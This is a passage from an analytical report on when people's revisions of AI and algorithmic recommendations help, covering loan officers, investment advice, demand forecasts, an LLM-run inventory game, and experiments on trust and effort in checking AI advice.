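Part of the officers' job is to approve some of the applicants the AI would reject, so the 61% doesn't necessarily mean that they doubt its ability to rank risk. Regulators had capped the lender's interest rate at 24%, so the AI could no longer make up for high risk by charging more. Competition was also pushing the lender to look for a broader range of clients. It brought officers back partly to find good borrowers whom the AI couldn't recognise from its data.

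The AI's ranking seems to contain useful information. Loans the AI recommended rejecting earned less than loans that both it and the officer approved, although they were also smaller and cheaper.

The 61% isn't a revision rate either, because its denominator contains only approved loans. According to Chen and colleagues, Chinese privacy law prevents the lender from keeping information about applicants it turned down. Very different behaviour could therefore produce the same figure:

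| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 550 |
| AI recommends approval, officer approves | 200 | 200 |
| AI recommends rejection, officer approves | 312 | 312 |
| AI recommends rejection, officer rejects | 488 | 38 |
| Share of approved loans the AI had rejected | 61% | 61% |
| Share of the AI's rejections that officers overrode | 39% | 89% |

Officers at lender A follow most of the AI's rejections, while officers at lender B follow hardly any. The lender can't tell from its data whether it is more like A or B.

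Chen and colleagues argue that the missing applications don't affect their estimate of the officers' value, because the AI and the officer agreed to reject them. This is largely right, since only revised decisions can change profit. But the lender also has to pay for officers' meetings with the applicants they rejected. A gain of ¥1,044 per approved loan would easily cover one half-hour meeting in most businesses, but it has to cover those meetings too.

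Officers may also have rejected some applicants whom the AI had approved, though the firm told the researchers that this rarely happens. Any such overrides are missing from the data, so nobody can tell whether they prevented bad loans or good ones.

### Soft information, personal ties and targets

In a meeting, officers can learn things that are hard to turn into data, such as whether a borrower's children would help to repay. Economists call this soft information, a form of private information. Chen and colleagues looked for it in the comments that officers wrote to justify their decisions. Research assistants labelled the topics in 2,000 comments, and the researchers trained a language model on these labels to label the rest.

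They then compared the officers' contribution on different kinds of loans, allowing for differences between months, industries and officers. The effects are in percentage points of the amount borrowed:

| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Effect on officer's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Comment mentions support from family | 12.7% | +0.46 |
| Comment explains a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15.0% | +0.44 |
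| Comment is long | 25.3% | +0.37 |
| Client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +0.22 |
| Comment discusses business prospects | 14.1% | +0.22 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5.0% | −1.00 |
| Officer has approved fewer loans than usual that day | 41.1% | −0.70 |
| Customer officer works in a remote area | 12.6% | −0.60 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | 38.3% | −1.47 |
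| Officer requests documents the AI has processed | 17.6% | −0.48 |
| Officer decides just before or after a holiday | 5.0% | −0.39 |
| Officer decides during the busiest hours | 25.6% | −0.23 |

Several of these effects are large compared with the average contribution of 0.21%. But each one, even together with the differences between months, industries and officers, explains only 1% to 2% of the variation between loans, so a lender couldn't use them to predict whether a particular override will make money.

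The evidence on incentives is stronger than the evidence on soft information. An officer who doubles a credit limit has more to justify than one who leaves it alone, and doubling the limit also raises the estimated contribution. Detailed comments might therefore be associated with higher profit even if the information in them were worthless. In one check, Chen and colleagues assumed that borrowers would draw the same amount whatever their limit, as long as the AI's limit allowed it. Under that assumption, only two of the five signs of soft information still had a positive effect, and one of those was weak. The effects of shared origins, remote customer officers and falling behind colleagues all remained clearly negative.

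The lender assigns applications at random, so officers can't pick borrowers from their home province. Favouritism is therefore a fairly convincing explanation for the one-point loss, although some of the loss could reflect differences between provinces that supply many officers and those that supply few.

Targets put more visible pressure on officers. A large screen in the lender's meeting room shows approvals in real time, so officers know when they are falling behind. An officer who needs one more approval before the end of the day has a reason to say yes that is unrelated to the borrower or to trust in the AI.

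Chen and colleagues treat two of the negative effects as signs of algorithm aversion. They reason that the AI is better at complicated cases, such as borrowers with several lenders, and that officers who request documents it has already processed don't trust its work. But officers may handle complicated cases badly without being averse to the AI, and checking a bank statement can be ordinary diligence. The effect of requesting documents is also no longer clear when the researchers control for all the other features together. The most direct evidence of aversion is one officer's remark to the researchers that "we have better judgement than the model".

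Until July 2024, the lender had no formal policy for evaluating officers, and they had reason to focus on the number of loans they approved. The policy it introduced that month gave equal weight to that number and to the default rate on their loans over the previous 12 months.

The officers' contribution then improved on some loans and worsened on others. The benefit on loans with family support rose from 0.20 to 0.79 points, and the loss on borrowers from the officer's home province shrank from 1.57 points to 0.31, no longer distinguishable from zero. But the loss in busy hours rose from nothing to 0.60 points, and the loss on borrowers with other loans rose from 1.32 to 1.72. Chen and colleagues suggest that officers paid closer attention to each loan, which made them more tired and less willing to rely on the AI.

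This comparison has no control group. At about the same time, the lender separated its loan department from the department that finds applicants, which could also have reduced the pressure to approve loans. The study also leaves out 6,791 loans with borrowing that wasn't yet due, and these probably came from late in the year more often than the other loans did.

### When disagreement with a lending algorithm helps

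Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, ran a field experiment on evaluating loan applications. Each evaluator first decided alone, then saw an algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision. Evaluators had either limited or rich information about applicants and either saw or didn't see the algorithm's rationale, which made four conditions.

The final decisions were better than those of either the evaluators or the algorithm alone. According to *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, Lu's research website, the researchers counted both correct approvals and correct rejections. This is an advantage over records of approved loans, which omit good borrowers whom the lender turned away.

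The algorithm was already highly accurate, so most disagreement with it would have been a mistake, and too much disagreement made decisions worse. In an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu said the improvement came from a fairly small number of cases where evaluators corrected the algorithm's errors.

The same evaluator can improve decisions with some overrides and worsen them with others. Suppose an algorithm is wrong about 100 of 1,000 applications. An evaluator overrides 40 recommendations that don't fit the reasons given for them. If 30 of the 40 were wrong, the evaluator corrects 30 decisions and spoils 10, for a net gain of 20. The evaluator then overrides another 100 on a hunch, but only 15 of these were wrong, so this corrects 15 decisions and spoils 85. The revision rate has risen from 4% to 14%, and the net gain of 20 has become a net loss of 50.

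Wang and colleagues use the term "algorithm self-contradiction" for cases such as an algorithm recommending approval while its rationale highlights factors that point to a high risk of default. In the experiment, evaluators disagreed more often when the algorithm contradicted itself, and those disagreements were more likely to be right.

Evaluators who made decisions differently from the algorithm disagreed with it more, but their results were no better. A lender that hires people with unusual views to challenge its algorithm may therefore get a higher revision rate without better results. It needs people who can tell when the algorithm is likely to be wrong.

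Lu also said that showing the rationale didn't substantially increase the rate of disagreement but made overrides more selective and effective. So two groups of evaluators with similar revision rates made decisions of different quality. But showing the rationale improved the joint decisions only when evaluators had rich information, and made them worse when evaluators had limited information.

One possible reason is that evaluators need facts to check a rationale. If the rationale is an applicant's unstable income, an evaluator with the full file can check whether the income really is unstable. With only a few details, the evaluator can dispute the rationale but can't test it. Tapestry's allocators may have been in a similar position when they made up stories to explain away an algorithm's recommendations.

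Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, found a similar pattern in another field experiment, at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators reduced defaults, compared with the algorithm alone, when they had both extensive information and the algorithm's explanations. With only one of the two, they did no better than the algorithm. According to Lu's website, the combination prompted evaluators to reconsider and to notice connections that the algorithm had missed. The two experiments support each other, but they aren't fully independent evidence because they share two authors and involve similar loans.

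Making more correct decisions also doesn't guarantee more profit, because approving a borrower who defaults costs much more than rejecting one who would have repaid. Suppose a loan earns ¥8,000 if the borrower repays and loses ¥40,000 if the borrower defaults. To break even, an evaluator has to be right 83% of the time when approving applicants the algorithm rejected, but only 17% of the time when rejecting applicants it approved, because each correct rejection saves ¥40,000 and each mistaken one gives up ¥8,000.

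Lu reports that the evaluators mainly reduced wrongful rejections, without significantly increasing approvals of borrowers who went on to default. That is good for applicants, but even a small rise in bad approvals could cancel the profit from many good ones. The break-even point also depends on how well the lender collects its debts. If the Chinese lender's collectors limited the loss on a bad loan to ¥2,000, an officer could profitably approve rejected applicants if just over 20% of them repaid. A lender with weaker collection could lose money with the same officers and revision rate.

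Soft information may also lose some of its value as applicants use AI themselves. Lu's website describes another experiment, in which 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 microloan applications and the researchers varied the share of applicants who had used a language model. When the share was 15% to 30%, evaluators approved more of the qualified applicants. At 60% to 75%, the applications became too similar to tell apart, and evaluators put in less effort and wrongly rejected more people. Officers who meet applicants face to face, even online, are probably less affected than evaluators who only read what applicants write.

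### Giving lenders more discretion

In 2020, Costello, Down and Mehta published a field experiment on trade credit, in which a supplier lets a customer pay later. All the lenders received recommendations from an automated system, and the researchers gave half the lenders more freedom to depart from them. Comparing the two groups avoids having to estimate what each overridden recommendation would have earned. According to Chen and colleagues, the lenders with more discretion reduced their credit risk by more on average, especially with private clients that had no social media accounts.

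That last detail fits the idea that people add most where an algorithm has little data, as the car-parts merchants did with new products. The experiment compares two groups of lenders, so its result includes any effect that discretion had on decisions the lenders left unchanged. But lower credit risk doesn't necessarily mean higher profit, because a supplier can reduce its risk by offering less credit and may lose sales as a result. Trade credit is also short-term and has no explicit interest rate, so the result may not apply to ordinary loans.

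### Investment advice that customers are more willing to follow

Unlike a loan officer's decision, which takes effect directly, a financial adviser's recommendation has value only if the customer acts on it. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large German savings bank to study how bankers changed an AI's advice and how customers responded.

The AI, a neural network trained on about a million past loans, assessed personal loans in which customers could invest. It predicted defaults with 73% accuracy. Twenty-seven experienced bankers each assessed ten loans, first alone and then with the AI's risk rating. They recommended whether to invest and could earn €10 for a correct recommendation.

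The bankers' recommendations matched the AI's in 70% of the 270 final assessments. The bankers saw only the AI's risk rating, not its recommendation, so the other 30% isn't quite a revision rate. A banker could agree that a loan was moderately risky and still reach a different conclusion from the AI's about investing in it.

The bankers' recommendations were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yang and colleagues conclude that the bankers didn't make the advice worse. The published figures imply a 95% interval of roughly −8 to +2 points for the difference, so a moderate loss of accuracy is still possible. The figures also imply that the bankers were right in about 45% of the cases where they differed from the AI.

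The bankers had little chance to do better than the AI. They saw the same seven facts about each loan, such as the borrower's income and the purpose of the loan, and they never met the borrower. Unlike the Chinese loan officers, they had no soft information to add.

The researchers then recruited customers at two bank branches and analysed the decisions of 130 of them. Customers considered ten loans, with €100 to invest in each. They decided once without advice and once with it, and a lottery determined who would receive the real outcome of one decision. The researchers told each customer, at random, that the advice came from an AI, from a banker working with an AI, or from a banker. The last two groups received identical advice, which was the bankers' most common final answer for each loan.

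Customers were 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow the advice when they knew a banker had worked on it with the AI than when it came from the AI alone. This estimate accounts for differences in the advice the two groups received. On the four loans where the advice was identical, customers followed it 79.2% of the time with a banker involved and 68.3% without.

On those four loans, the bankers had changed nothing. The profit identity would therefore put the value of their review at zero, because it assumes that an unchanged recommendation earns the same whether or not a person has reviewed it. That is a safe assumption for a price on a website, but not for advice that a customer can ignore. The missing gain per customer is

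$$\text{gain from uptake} = \Delta u \times v$$

where $\Delta u$ is the increase in the share of customers who follow the advice and $v$ is the average benefit of following it. If following the advice is worth €8, an increase of 10.9 points is worth about €0.87 for each customer and loan. If the advice is bad and following it costs €8, the same increase loses €0.87.

In the experiment, the advice was right for seven of the ten loans, and customers were better off because they followed it more. Yang and colleagues measured the customers' returns but not the bank's profit. The bankers took about ten minutes to assess their ten loans twice. A bank could spread the cost of that time across all its customers if it gave them the same advice, but not if it reviewed each customer's advice separately.

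Customers followed the advice about as often when they believed it came from a banker alone, so they don't seem to have thought that the banker and the AI made a better team. The effect was stronger for riskier loans, and a further online experiment suggested that people felt more emotional trust in advice with a human behind it. This gives a bank a commercial reason to keep a banker who never changes the AI's advice, even though that banker doesn't make the advice more accurate.

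## Demand forecasts and an inventory game: when revisions raise profit in the laboratory

To value the Chinese loan officers' revisions, researchers had to estimate what each loan would have earned on the AI's terms. In a laboratory, they know how demand turned out, so they can calculate how well a recommendation would have done.

Two studies of this advantage had quite different results. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2025) found that people adjusted an algorithm's demand forecasts in much the same way whether or not they knew something useful, which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), people who could revise a language model's orders in an inventory game earned about 11% more than the model did alone.

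### Blending two forecasts in fixed proportions

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong asked online participants to predict demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended towards what the researchers call naive advice weighting. They averaged their own prediction and the algorithm's, using the same weights for every product, whether or not they had valuable private information about it. If $h$ is the person's own estimate, $a$ is the algorithm's and $w$ is the fixed weight on the person's own, the final prediction is

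$$f = wh + (1-w)a$$

Suppose the algorithm predicts sales of 100, a buyer expects 140, and $w$ is 0.3. The buyer's final prediction is 0.3 × 140 + 0.7 × 100 = 112, so the weight on advice is 0.7. Now suppose these numbers come up for two products, but the buyer has private information about only one of them:

| | Coat | Scarf |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's prediction | 100 | 100 |
| Buyer's own estimate | 140 | 140 |
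| Buyer's reason for the higher figure | The coat is spreading on social media | A hunch |
| Buyer's final prediction | 112 | 112 |
| Actual demand | 140 | 100 |
| Error | 28 | 12 |

The buyer changes both predictions, so the revision rate is 100%. It would be the same if the buyer had useful information about both products, or about neither. The size of the revisions is no more informative, since each is 12 units. A buyer who changed the coat prediction to 140 and kept the scarf prediction would have a revision rate of 50% and make no errors.

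A different fixed weight wouldn't reduce the average error in this example. With $w$ at 0.5, the buyer would be wrong by 20 on each product. With $w$ at 0.1, the errors would be 36 and 4, which also average 20. Persuading buyers to trust the algorithm more would therefore improve the scarf forecast and worsen the coat forecast by the same amount.

Blending has some merit because it avoids the largest mistakes. The buyer misses the coat's demand by 28, compared with the algorithm's 40. But this protection is weaker when both estimates come from the same data. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, study a related mistake called correlation neglect, treating overlapping sources as if they were independent. If one unusually busy week raised both forecasts, a buyer who takes the algorithm's forecast as confirmation counts that week twice.

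### Telling people which inputs the algorithm uses

In a second experiment, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong told participants which inputs the algorithm used. Participants became better at judging when and how to depart from its predictions, and their prediction error fell by 25%. In the example, a buyer who learns that the algorithm uses past sales but not social media can see that it has missed the coat's new popularity, and that there is nothing to add about the scarf.

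Disclosing the inputs worked even though participants couldn't see how the algorithm combined them. Compared with an explanation of the algorithm's reasoning, a list of inputs also gives people less material for the kind of made-up story that led Tapestry's allocators to overrule a simple algorithm.

Balakrishnan writes in *The Indispensable Human in the Age of AI* that researchers in the third experiment told participants to start from the algorithm's prediction and adjust it only for their private information. This reduced prediction error by 34%, and by 21% compared with disclosing the inputs alone. If the 34% compares them with participants who received neither kind of help, disclosure alone must have reduced error by about 16% in this experiment. That is less than in the second experiment, but still useful for such a simple change.

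The instruction helps because a person's estimate usually mixes private information with their own interpretation of data the algorithm already has. Suppose a buyer expects to sell 115 jackets based on past sales, then adds 25 because a celebrity has just worn one, for a total of 140. The algorithm's forecast from past sales, which is more accurate, is 100. Blending the two estimates with a weight of 0.3 on the buyer's gives 112, which includes less than a third of the celebrity adjustment and some of the buyer's misreading of past sales. Following the instruction adds the full 25 to the algorithm's 100, giving 125 and leaving out the misreading.

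The proof in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* gives another reason to ask people only for the adjustment. Their judgements contain random error, and less of it enters the forecast when they have fewer things to estimate.

A firm that adopted the instruction couldn't judge its success by whether the revision rate fell. The rate should fall to zero among buyers with no private information, but buyers who know something about every product should keep changing every forecast, often by more than before. The experiments also measured only prediction error, and the car-parts forecast trial showed that accuracy and profit don't always improve together.

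### Turning a manager's forecast into an order

Even a manager with a good forecast may order the wrong amount. In the "newsvendor" problem, a shop orders once before it knows demand, then loses money on unsold units and misses sales if it runs out. The best order depends on the whole range of possible demand, which a single forecast doesn't describe.

Flicker (2025), in *Managerial Insight and “Optimal” Algorithms*, derives that range from the manager's past forecasts, using a method called FIND (Forecast to Individualized Normative Distribution). Suppose a manager forecasts sales of 140, but after similar forecasts in the past, demand averaged 125 with a standard deviation of 30. FIND corrects for this optimism before choosing an order. If each sale earns 8 and each unsold unit loses 2, the shop should order enough to meet demand with a probability of 8/(8+2), or 80%. With normally distributed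 demand, that is about 150 units. If a sale earned 2 and an unsold unit lost 8, the probability would be 20%, and the same forecast would lead to an order of about 100.

According to the project's grant description on Grantome, a database of research grants, participants received a noisy signal about upcoming demand. The project aimed to compare managers who adjust a system's recommendations with software that takes in their knowledge and makes the final decision. FIND is software of the second kind. In the last four of Flicker's eight experiments, participants received the signal as images, colours or tones instead of numbers, and the method worked equally well. This is encouraging for firms whose managers have useful impressions that they can't easily quantify.

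A revision rate would not measure the manager's contribution here. The manager supplies a forecast and the software uses it to place the order, so the manager's knowledge influences every order even though there may be no overrides to count.

### An inventory game with three ways of working

Baek and colleagues measured profit directly. Their game covers one product over a series of periods. In each period, the player sees the stock on hand, the orders on the way, past demand and a description of the product, then decides how much to order. Some deliveries take several periods. If the shop runs out, it loses the sale, while unsold units stay in stock for the next period. Total profit is

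$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(p\,s_t - h\,I_{t+1}\right)$$

where $p$ is the profit margin per unit, $s_t$ is the number of units sold in period $t$, $h$ is the cost of holding one unit for a period, and $I_{t+1}$ is the stock left over.

Suppose the margin is 4 per unit, the holding cost is 1 per unit and customers want 100 units in each of two periods. The shop has 120 units in the first period, so it sells 100, keeps 20 and makes 400 − 20 = 380. Another 60 units arrive in the second period, so it sells 80 and makes 320. Total profit is 700.

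To compare products, the researchers divide profit by what the shop would make if it met all demand and had nothing left over. Here that is 4 × 200 = 800, so normalised profit is 700/800, or 0.875. The measure counts any loss as zero, so a player who loses heavily gets the same score as one who breaks even. If any participants made losses, the average for people is therefore too high.

The game's standard formula estimates demand from past sales and sets a target for the total stock on hand and on the way. It recommends ordering enough to reach that target, up to a cap that prevents very large orders. A language model can then read that recommendation, along with the product description and the dates, and accept or change it.

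Participants played in a classroom under three arrangements. In one, they saw the formula's recommendation and placed the order. In another, they also saw the language model's recommendation and its written reasons. In the third, the model placed the orders and participants could give it written guidance every four periods. Each of the 69 participants was due to play three products, one under each arrangement, with the arrangements in random order. They fully or partly completed 187 of the 207 possible games.

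| Who places the order | Average normalised profit | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 | |
| Language model, advised by the formula | 0.482 | ±0.007 |
| Person, advised by the formula | 0.466 | ±0.025 |
| Person, advised by the language model and the formula | 0.534 | ±0.020 |
| Language model, with guidance from a person | 0.464 | ±0.018 |

People added 0.090 to the formula's result and 0.052 to the language model's. The language model's recommendations were better, so there was less to correct, but people working with the language model earned the most. A firm that judged its reviewers only by how much they added to the system's own result could prefer the worse system.

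The gain of 0.052 does not subtract the cost of people's time. If meeting all demand without leftovers would earn €10,000, participants' revisions to the model's orders would add about €520. That might justify a quick look at each order for an important product, but not for thousands of products that each earn very little.

Written guidance didn't help. The average was slightly lower than for the language model alone, though that difference could be chance, and clearly lower than when people could revise every order. Participants giving guidance could intervene only every four periods and had to rely on the model to turn their comments into the right quantities. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger model or a better way of giving guidance could narrow or reverse the gap.

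### When to change the forecast and when to override the order

The language model itself revises the formula's recommendations. Baek and colleagues tested it on 1,320 simulated cases, some with invented demand and others with sales histories from the fashion retailer H&M. They compared having the model estimate demand and delivery times for the formula to use with having it place the order itself after seeing the formula's recommendation.

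Neither car-parts trial made this comparison. These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash, one of the three language models the researchers tested:

| | Formula alone | Model changes the inputs | Model can override the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented demand, reliable delivery | 0.677 | 0.709 | 0.689 |
| Real demand, reliable delivery | 0.486 | 0.537 | 0.525 |
| Random delays and lost orders | 0.154 | 0.218 | 0.385 |

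When delivery was reliable, changing the formula's inputs worked slightly better than overriding its output, because the language model could spot a shift in demand and leave the arithmetic to the formula. When orders could be lost, overriding worked much better, because the formula could not account for orders that would never arrive. So having people supply forecasts and leave the decision to an algorithm seems sensible only while the algorithm's assumptions hold. These results come from a language model making the revisions, though, and people may behave differently.

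Where demand was steady and delivery reliable, the formula alone earned 0.802. The model's overrides reduced this to 0.771, probably because it treated random changes as patterns. The model also responded weakly to costs, tending to hold a lot of stock even when doing so was expensive. As running out became more expensive relative to holding stock, the share of periods with stock left over rose from 47% to 60% under the formula alone, but only from 67% to 74% with the model's overrides.

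### When participants changed the model's orders

Participants' orders often differed most from the language model's just after demand jumped. They ordered fewer blazers than the model in summer and more as autumn approached, when people buy more blazers. Participants who gave written guidance also mentioned the season and recent changes in demand.

Some orders for the third product never arrived. Suppose the formula's target is 400 units, the shelf is empty and 300 units are supposedly on the way. The formula recommends ordering 100. If 200 of the 300 will never arrive, the shop will end up with 200 units, and a player who notices should order 300. The language model sometimes missed these losses and followed the formula. Participants ordered more than the model throughout the later periods.

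One such discovery can produce a long run of overrides. After the player orders 300, the formula counts 600 units on the way, including the 200 lost ones. If the shop then sells 100, the formula counts 500 units and recommends ordering nothing, although only 300 exist. The player has to order 100 despite the recommendation, and again each time another 100 are sold. The log would show an override in every period, although the player and the formula differ only over the 200 missing units.

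The main text of Baek and colleagues' paper reports the average difference between participants' orders and the model's, but not the revision rate, which can't be calculated from that average. If five people order 50 units more than the model and five order 50 less, the average difference is zero, but the revision rate is 100%. The researchers recorded every order, so they could calculate the rate.

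The timing of these changes also doesn't prove that participants used their judgement selectively, because naive advice weighting could produce the same pattern. Someone who always moves 30% of the way from the model's order to their own preferred one would depart from the model most after a jump in demand, when the two orders are likely to differ most. Participants' changes were profitable on average, but some may have been overreactions to a single busy period.

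### How many people did better than both

People working with AI can score higher on average than both people alone and the AI alone, even if no individual beats both their own solo score and the AI's. Suppose one player would score 0.40 alone, another 0.56, and the AI 0.50. The weaker player copies the AI and gets 0.50, while the stronger one ignores it and gets 0.56. Their average is 0.53, higher than both their solo average of 0.48 and the AI's 0.50, but each player only matched the better of their own solo score and the AI's.

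Baek and colleagues therefore define each person's gain as

$$\text{gain}_i = y_i^{\text{with AI}} - \max\left(y_i^{\text{alone}},\; y^{\text{AI}}\right)$$

where $y$ is normalised profit. "Alone" here means without the language model, since participants always had the formula's advice. Nobody played the same product both with and without the language model, so the researchers can't calculate this gain for any individual. But they can work out the smallest share of people who must have gained.

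Take a score of 0.50. Suppose that for 70% of people, the better of the two solo results would be 0.50 or less, but only 40% of people score 0.50 or less with the AI's help. At least 30% of people must then have moved from one side of that score to the other. The researchers make this comparison at every possible score $t$ and use the largest gap:

$$\text{share who gained} \geq \max_t\left[F_{\text{solo}}(t) - F_{\text{with AI}}(t)\right]$$

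$F_{\text{solo}}(t)$ is the share of people whose better solo result is at most $t$, and $F_{\text{with AI}}(t)$ is the share whose result with AI is at most $t$. The researchers estimate $F_{\text{solo}}(t)$ from people who had only the formula's advice, replacing any score below the AI's with the AI's score.

| Product | Average gain per person | Minimum share who gained | 95% interval for that share |
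|---|---|---|---|
| First | +0.048 | 60.5% | 36.0% to 80.5% |
| Second (the blazer) | −0.012 | 30.2% | 12.0% to 58.0% |
| Third (with lost orders) | +0.022 | 35.9% | 15.6% to 66.0% |

The estimated minimum share is between 30% and 60%, depending on the product, and the true share could be higher. But this share includes people who gained only a tiny amount, and it doesn't subtract other people's losses. For the blazer, the average gain was slightly negative, so if the estimates are right, total losses must have exceeded total gains. Only the first product's average gain was clearly different from zero.

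Averaged over the three products, the gain per person was about 0.019. The gain was 0.050 when measured against the better of the average person and the AI on each product. The smaller figure comes from a harder test, in which each person can rely on either themselves or the AI, whichever would have done better.

The bound also looks more certain than it is. Each combination of product and arrangement had only about 21 people. Chance alone would make two groups of that size from the same population differ by up to about 17 percentage points on average at the score where the gap is largest. That largest gap can never be negative, so the intervals in the table would almost certainly exclude zero even if nobody had gained. The 60.5% for the first product is much too large for chance to explain, but the evidence for the other two is weaker than their intervals make it look.

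### Three products and one group of students

The participants were students who volunteered to play in class, with no effect on their grades. An experienced buyer might know more about blazers or notice a missing delivery sooner, but might also be more attached to old habits, as Zara's managers seem to have been, or have less time to think about each order.

Everyone played the same three products with the same demand histories. The margins of error are small, so other students would probably get similar results on these products, but results for a fourth product could differ. One of the three products had lost orders, which the formula handles particularly badly. People would have less to correct in a shop with reliable suppliers, and if its demand were also steady, overrides might well reduce profit.

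The researchers tested small, fast language models, including Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 Mini, which newer models have since surpassed. A newer model might detect most lost orders without help, and people who kept changing its orders as often as before could then lower profit instead of raising it. It might also make better use of written guidance, which would take less of people's time than checking every order. Baek and colleagues have released the game and the test cases, so a firm could repeat the comparison with a newer model and its own buyers.

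## Experiments that separate trust from effort, reputation and unnoticed influence

The inventory game measured whether people's revisions earned money, but not why people made them. The revision rate alone doesn't show how much people trust a system. People who say they trust an AI follow it more often, but researchers have also changed the revision rate by giving people a more accurate AI, by letting an evaluator see how often they followed it, and by secretly choosing which option an AI agent would favour. These experiments measured choices, accuracy or people's ratings, and none measured a firm's profit.

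### Trust ratings and switching

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, asked people to rate their trust in an AI after each of 30 decisions. Sixty people answered science questions, and 20 doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. For each decision, participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated, from 0 to 10, how much they trusted the AI to help them.

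When the AI contradicted people's first answer, they were more likely to switch to its answer if they had rated their trust in it highly after the previous decision. The correlation between the trust rating and the switching rate was 0.80 to 0.95, depending on the task and the AI. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

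These results support the usual inference, but less strongly than the correlations suggest. The researchers pooled all the decisions at each trust rating and correlated the rating with the average switching rate, which hides most of the variation between people and between decisions. Suppose people disagree with an AI 100 times when their trust is low and switch to its recommendation 30 times, then disagree 100 times when their trust is high and switch 60 times. With only two averages, the correlation is 1, even though people with high trust account for 40 of the 110 overrides.

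Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to estimate people's trust from records of their interactions with the AI, as a manager with a log would have to do. None of their methods accurately identified when trust was low or high. An override rate over hundreds of decisions is better evidence of trust than a single override, but only if nothing else affects how often people override.

Things other than trust clearly affect whether people accept an AI's answer. In a further experiment with science questions, some people whose trust was above 8 had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer before they could give their own. They accepted fewer wrong answers than equally trusting people who could answer at once. Trust ratings may partly reflect people's doubts about themselves. Someone who finds the questions hard has reason both to value the AI's help and to switch to its answer more often.

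Experience with AI also affects how much people rely on it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with the help of a human or AI decision aid. People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject its help. People with a little background relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. General trust in AI and the difficulty of the task also had an effect. The researchers couldn't assign people's background at random, so some of the pattern may come from other differences, such as education. Still, two offices of the same firm may have different revision rates because their staff have different experience with AI.

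### Effort: when a better AI gets less scrutiny

A person who accepts a recommendation may have checked it and agreed, or may not have checked it at all. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) argues that a more accurate AI can make people less likely to check, to the point where they make worse decisions.

In a simplified version of Dell'Acqua's model, a recruiter can accept an AI's view of a candidate or pay a cost $C$, in time and attention, to find out the truth. If the AI is right with probability $q$, the recruiter checks only when

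$$1 - q > C$$

Suppose $C$ is 0.2, so for the recruiter, the effort of checking cancels out a fifth of the value of a correct decision. If the AI is right 70% of the time, the chance of a mistake is 0.3, so the recruiter checks every candidate and is always right. If the AI is right 85% of the time, the chance of a mistake is only 0.15, so the recruiter stops checking. The recruiter's accuracy then falls from 100% to 85%, even though the AI has improved by 15 points.

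The recruiter in this example is sensible to accept the recommendation without checking, since accepting is worth 0.85 and checking is worth only 0.8 after subtracting the effort. The employer may disagree if a bad hire costs far more than a few minutes of a recruiter's time. In the model, checking also always reveals the truth. If recruiters still make many mistakes after checking, a better AI is more likely to improve their decisions.

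Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to each review 44 job applications and decide which candidates to interview. The job required mathematical ability, and the applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so each decision had a right answer. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. Recruiters knew how accurate their AI was. They practised on 12 applications with feedback, and the analysis covers the other 32.

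Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate followed its recommendations more often than recruiters whose AI was 75% accurate. They also spent less time on each application and clicked on fewer sections of it. Both groups were more accurate than recruiters without AI, but the group with the better AI, which revised fewer recommendations, was less accurate than the other.

The evidence for that last result is mixed. Dell'Acqua measured accuracy both as the share of correct decisions and on a ten-point scale that also counts the recruiter's confidence. The difference between the two AIs was statistically clear only on the ten-point scale, where a recruiter who correctly invites a candidate scores 10 if extremely confident and 6 if not confident at all. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how sure recruiters felt, which wouldn't change who got an interview.

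Dell'Acqua also estimates that following the AI more often reduced accuracy. That estimate assumes that which AI recruiters used affected their accuracy only through how often they followed it. But the two AIs also gave different advice, so the estimate can't isolate the effect of following the AI more often.

The experiment also doesn't fully separate effort from trust. Recruiters knew that the 85% AI was more accurate, so they presumably trusted it more, and with good reason. Their lower revision rate probably reflected that trust, but it isn't evidence that they had reviewed the recommendations and found them sound. A firm could check whether its staff review recommendations by recording how long they spend on each one and what they open before deciding, as Dell'Acqua did.

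Recruiters could have been right about 85% of the time by copying the better AI, which would have taken almost no time, so this result doesn't show that a firm should buy the worse one. The worse AI is worth buying only if recruiters working with it beat 85% by enough to pay for their work.

Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the 75% AI's advantage. They did better than less experienced recruiters with that AI, but worse with the 85% AI and with the AI that was always right, where every override was a mistake. Dell'Acqua's explanation is that experienced recruiters were more inclined to think for themselves, whatever advice they received.

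Effort can also raise the revision rate. Following the algorithm meant extra work for the vending-machine workers in Tokyo, which may have led them to override it more often.

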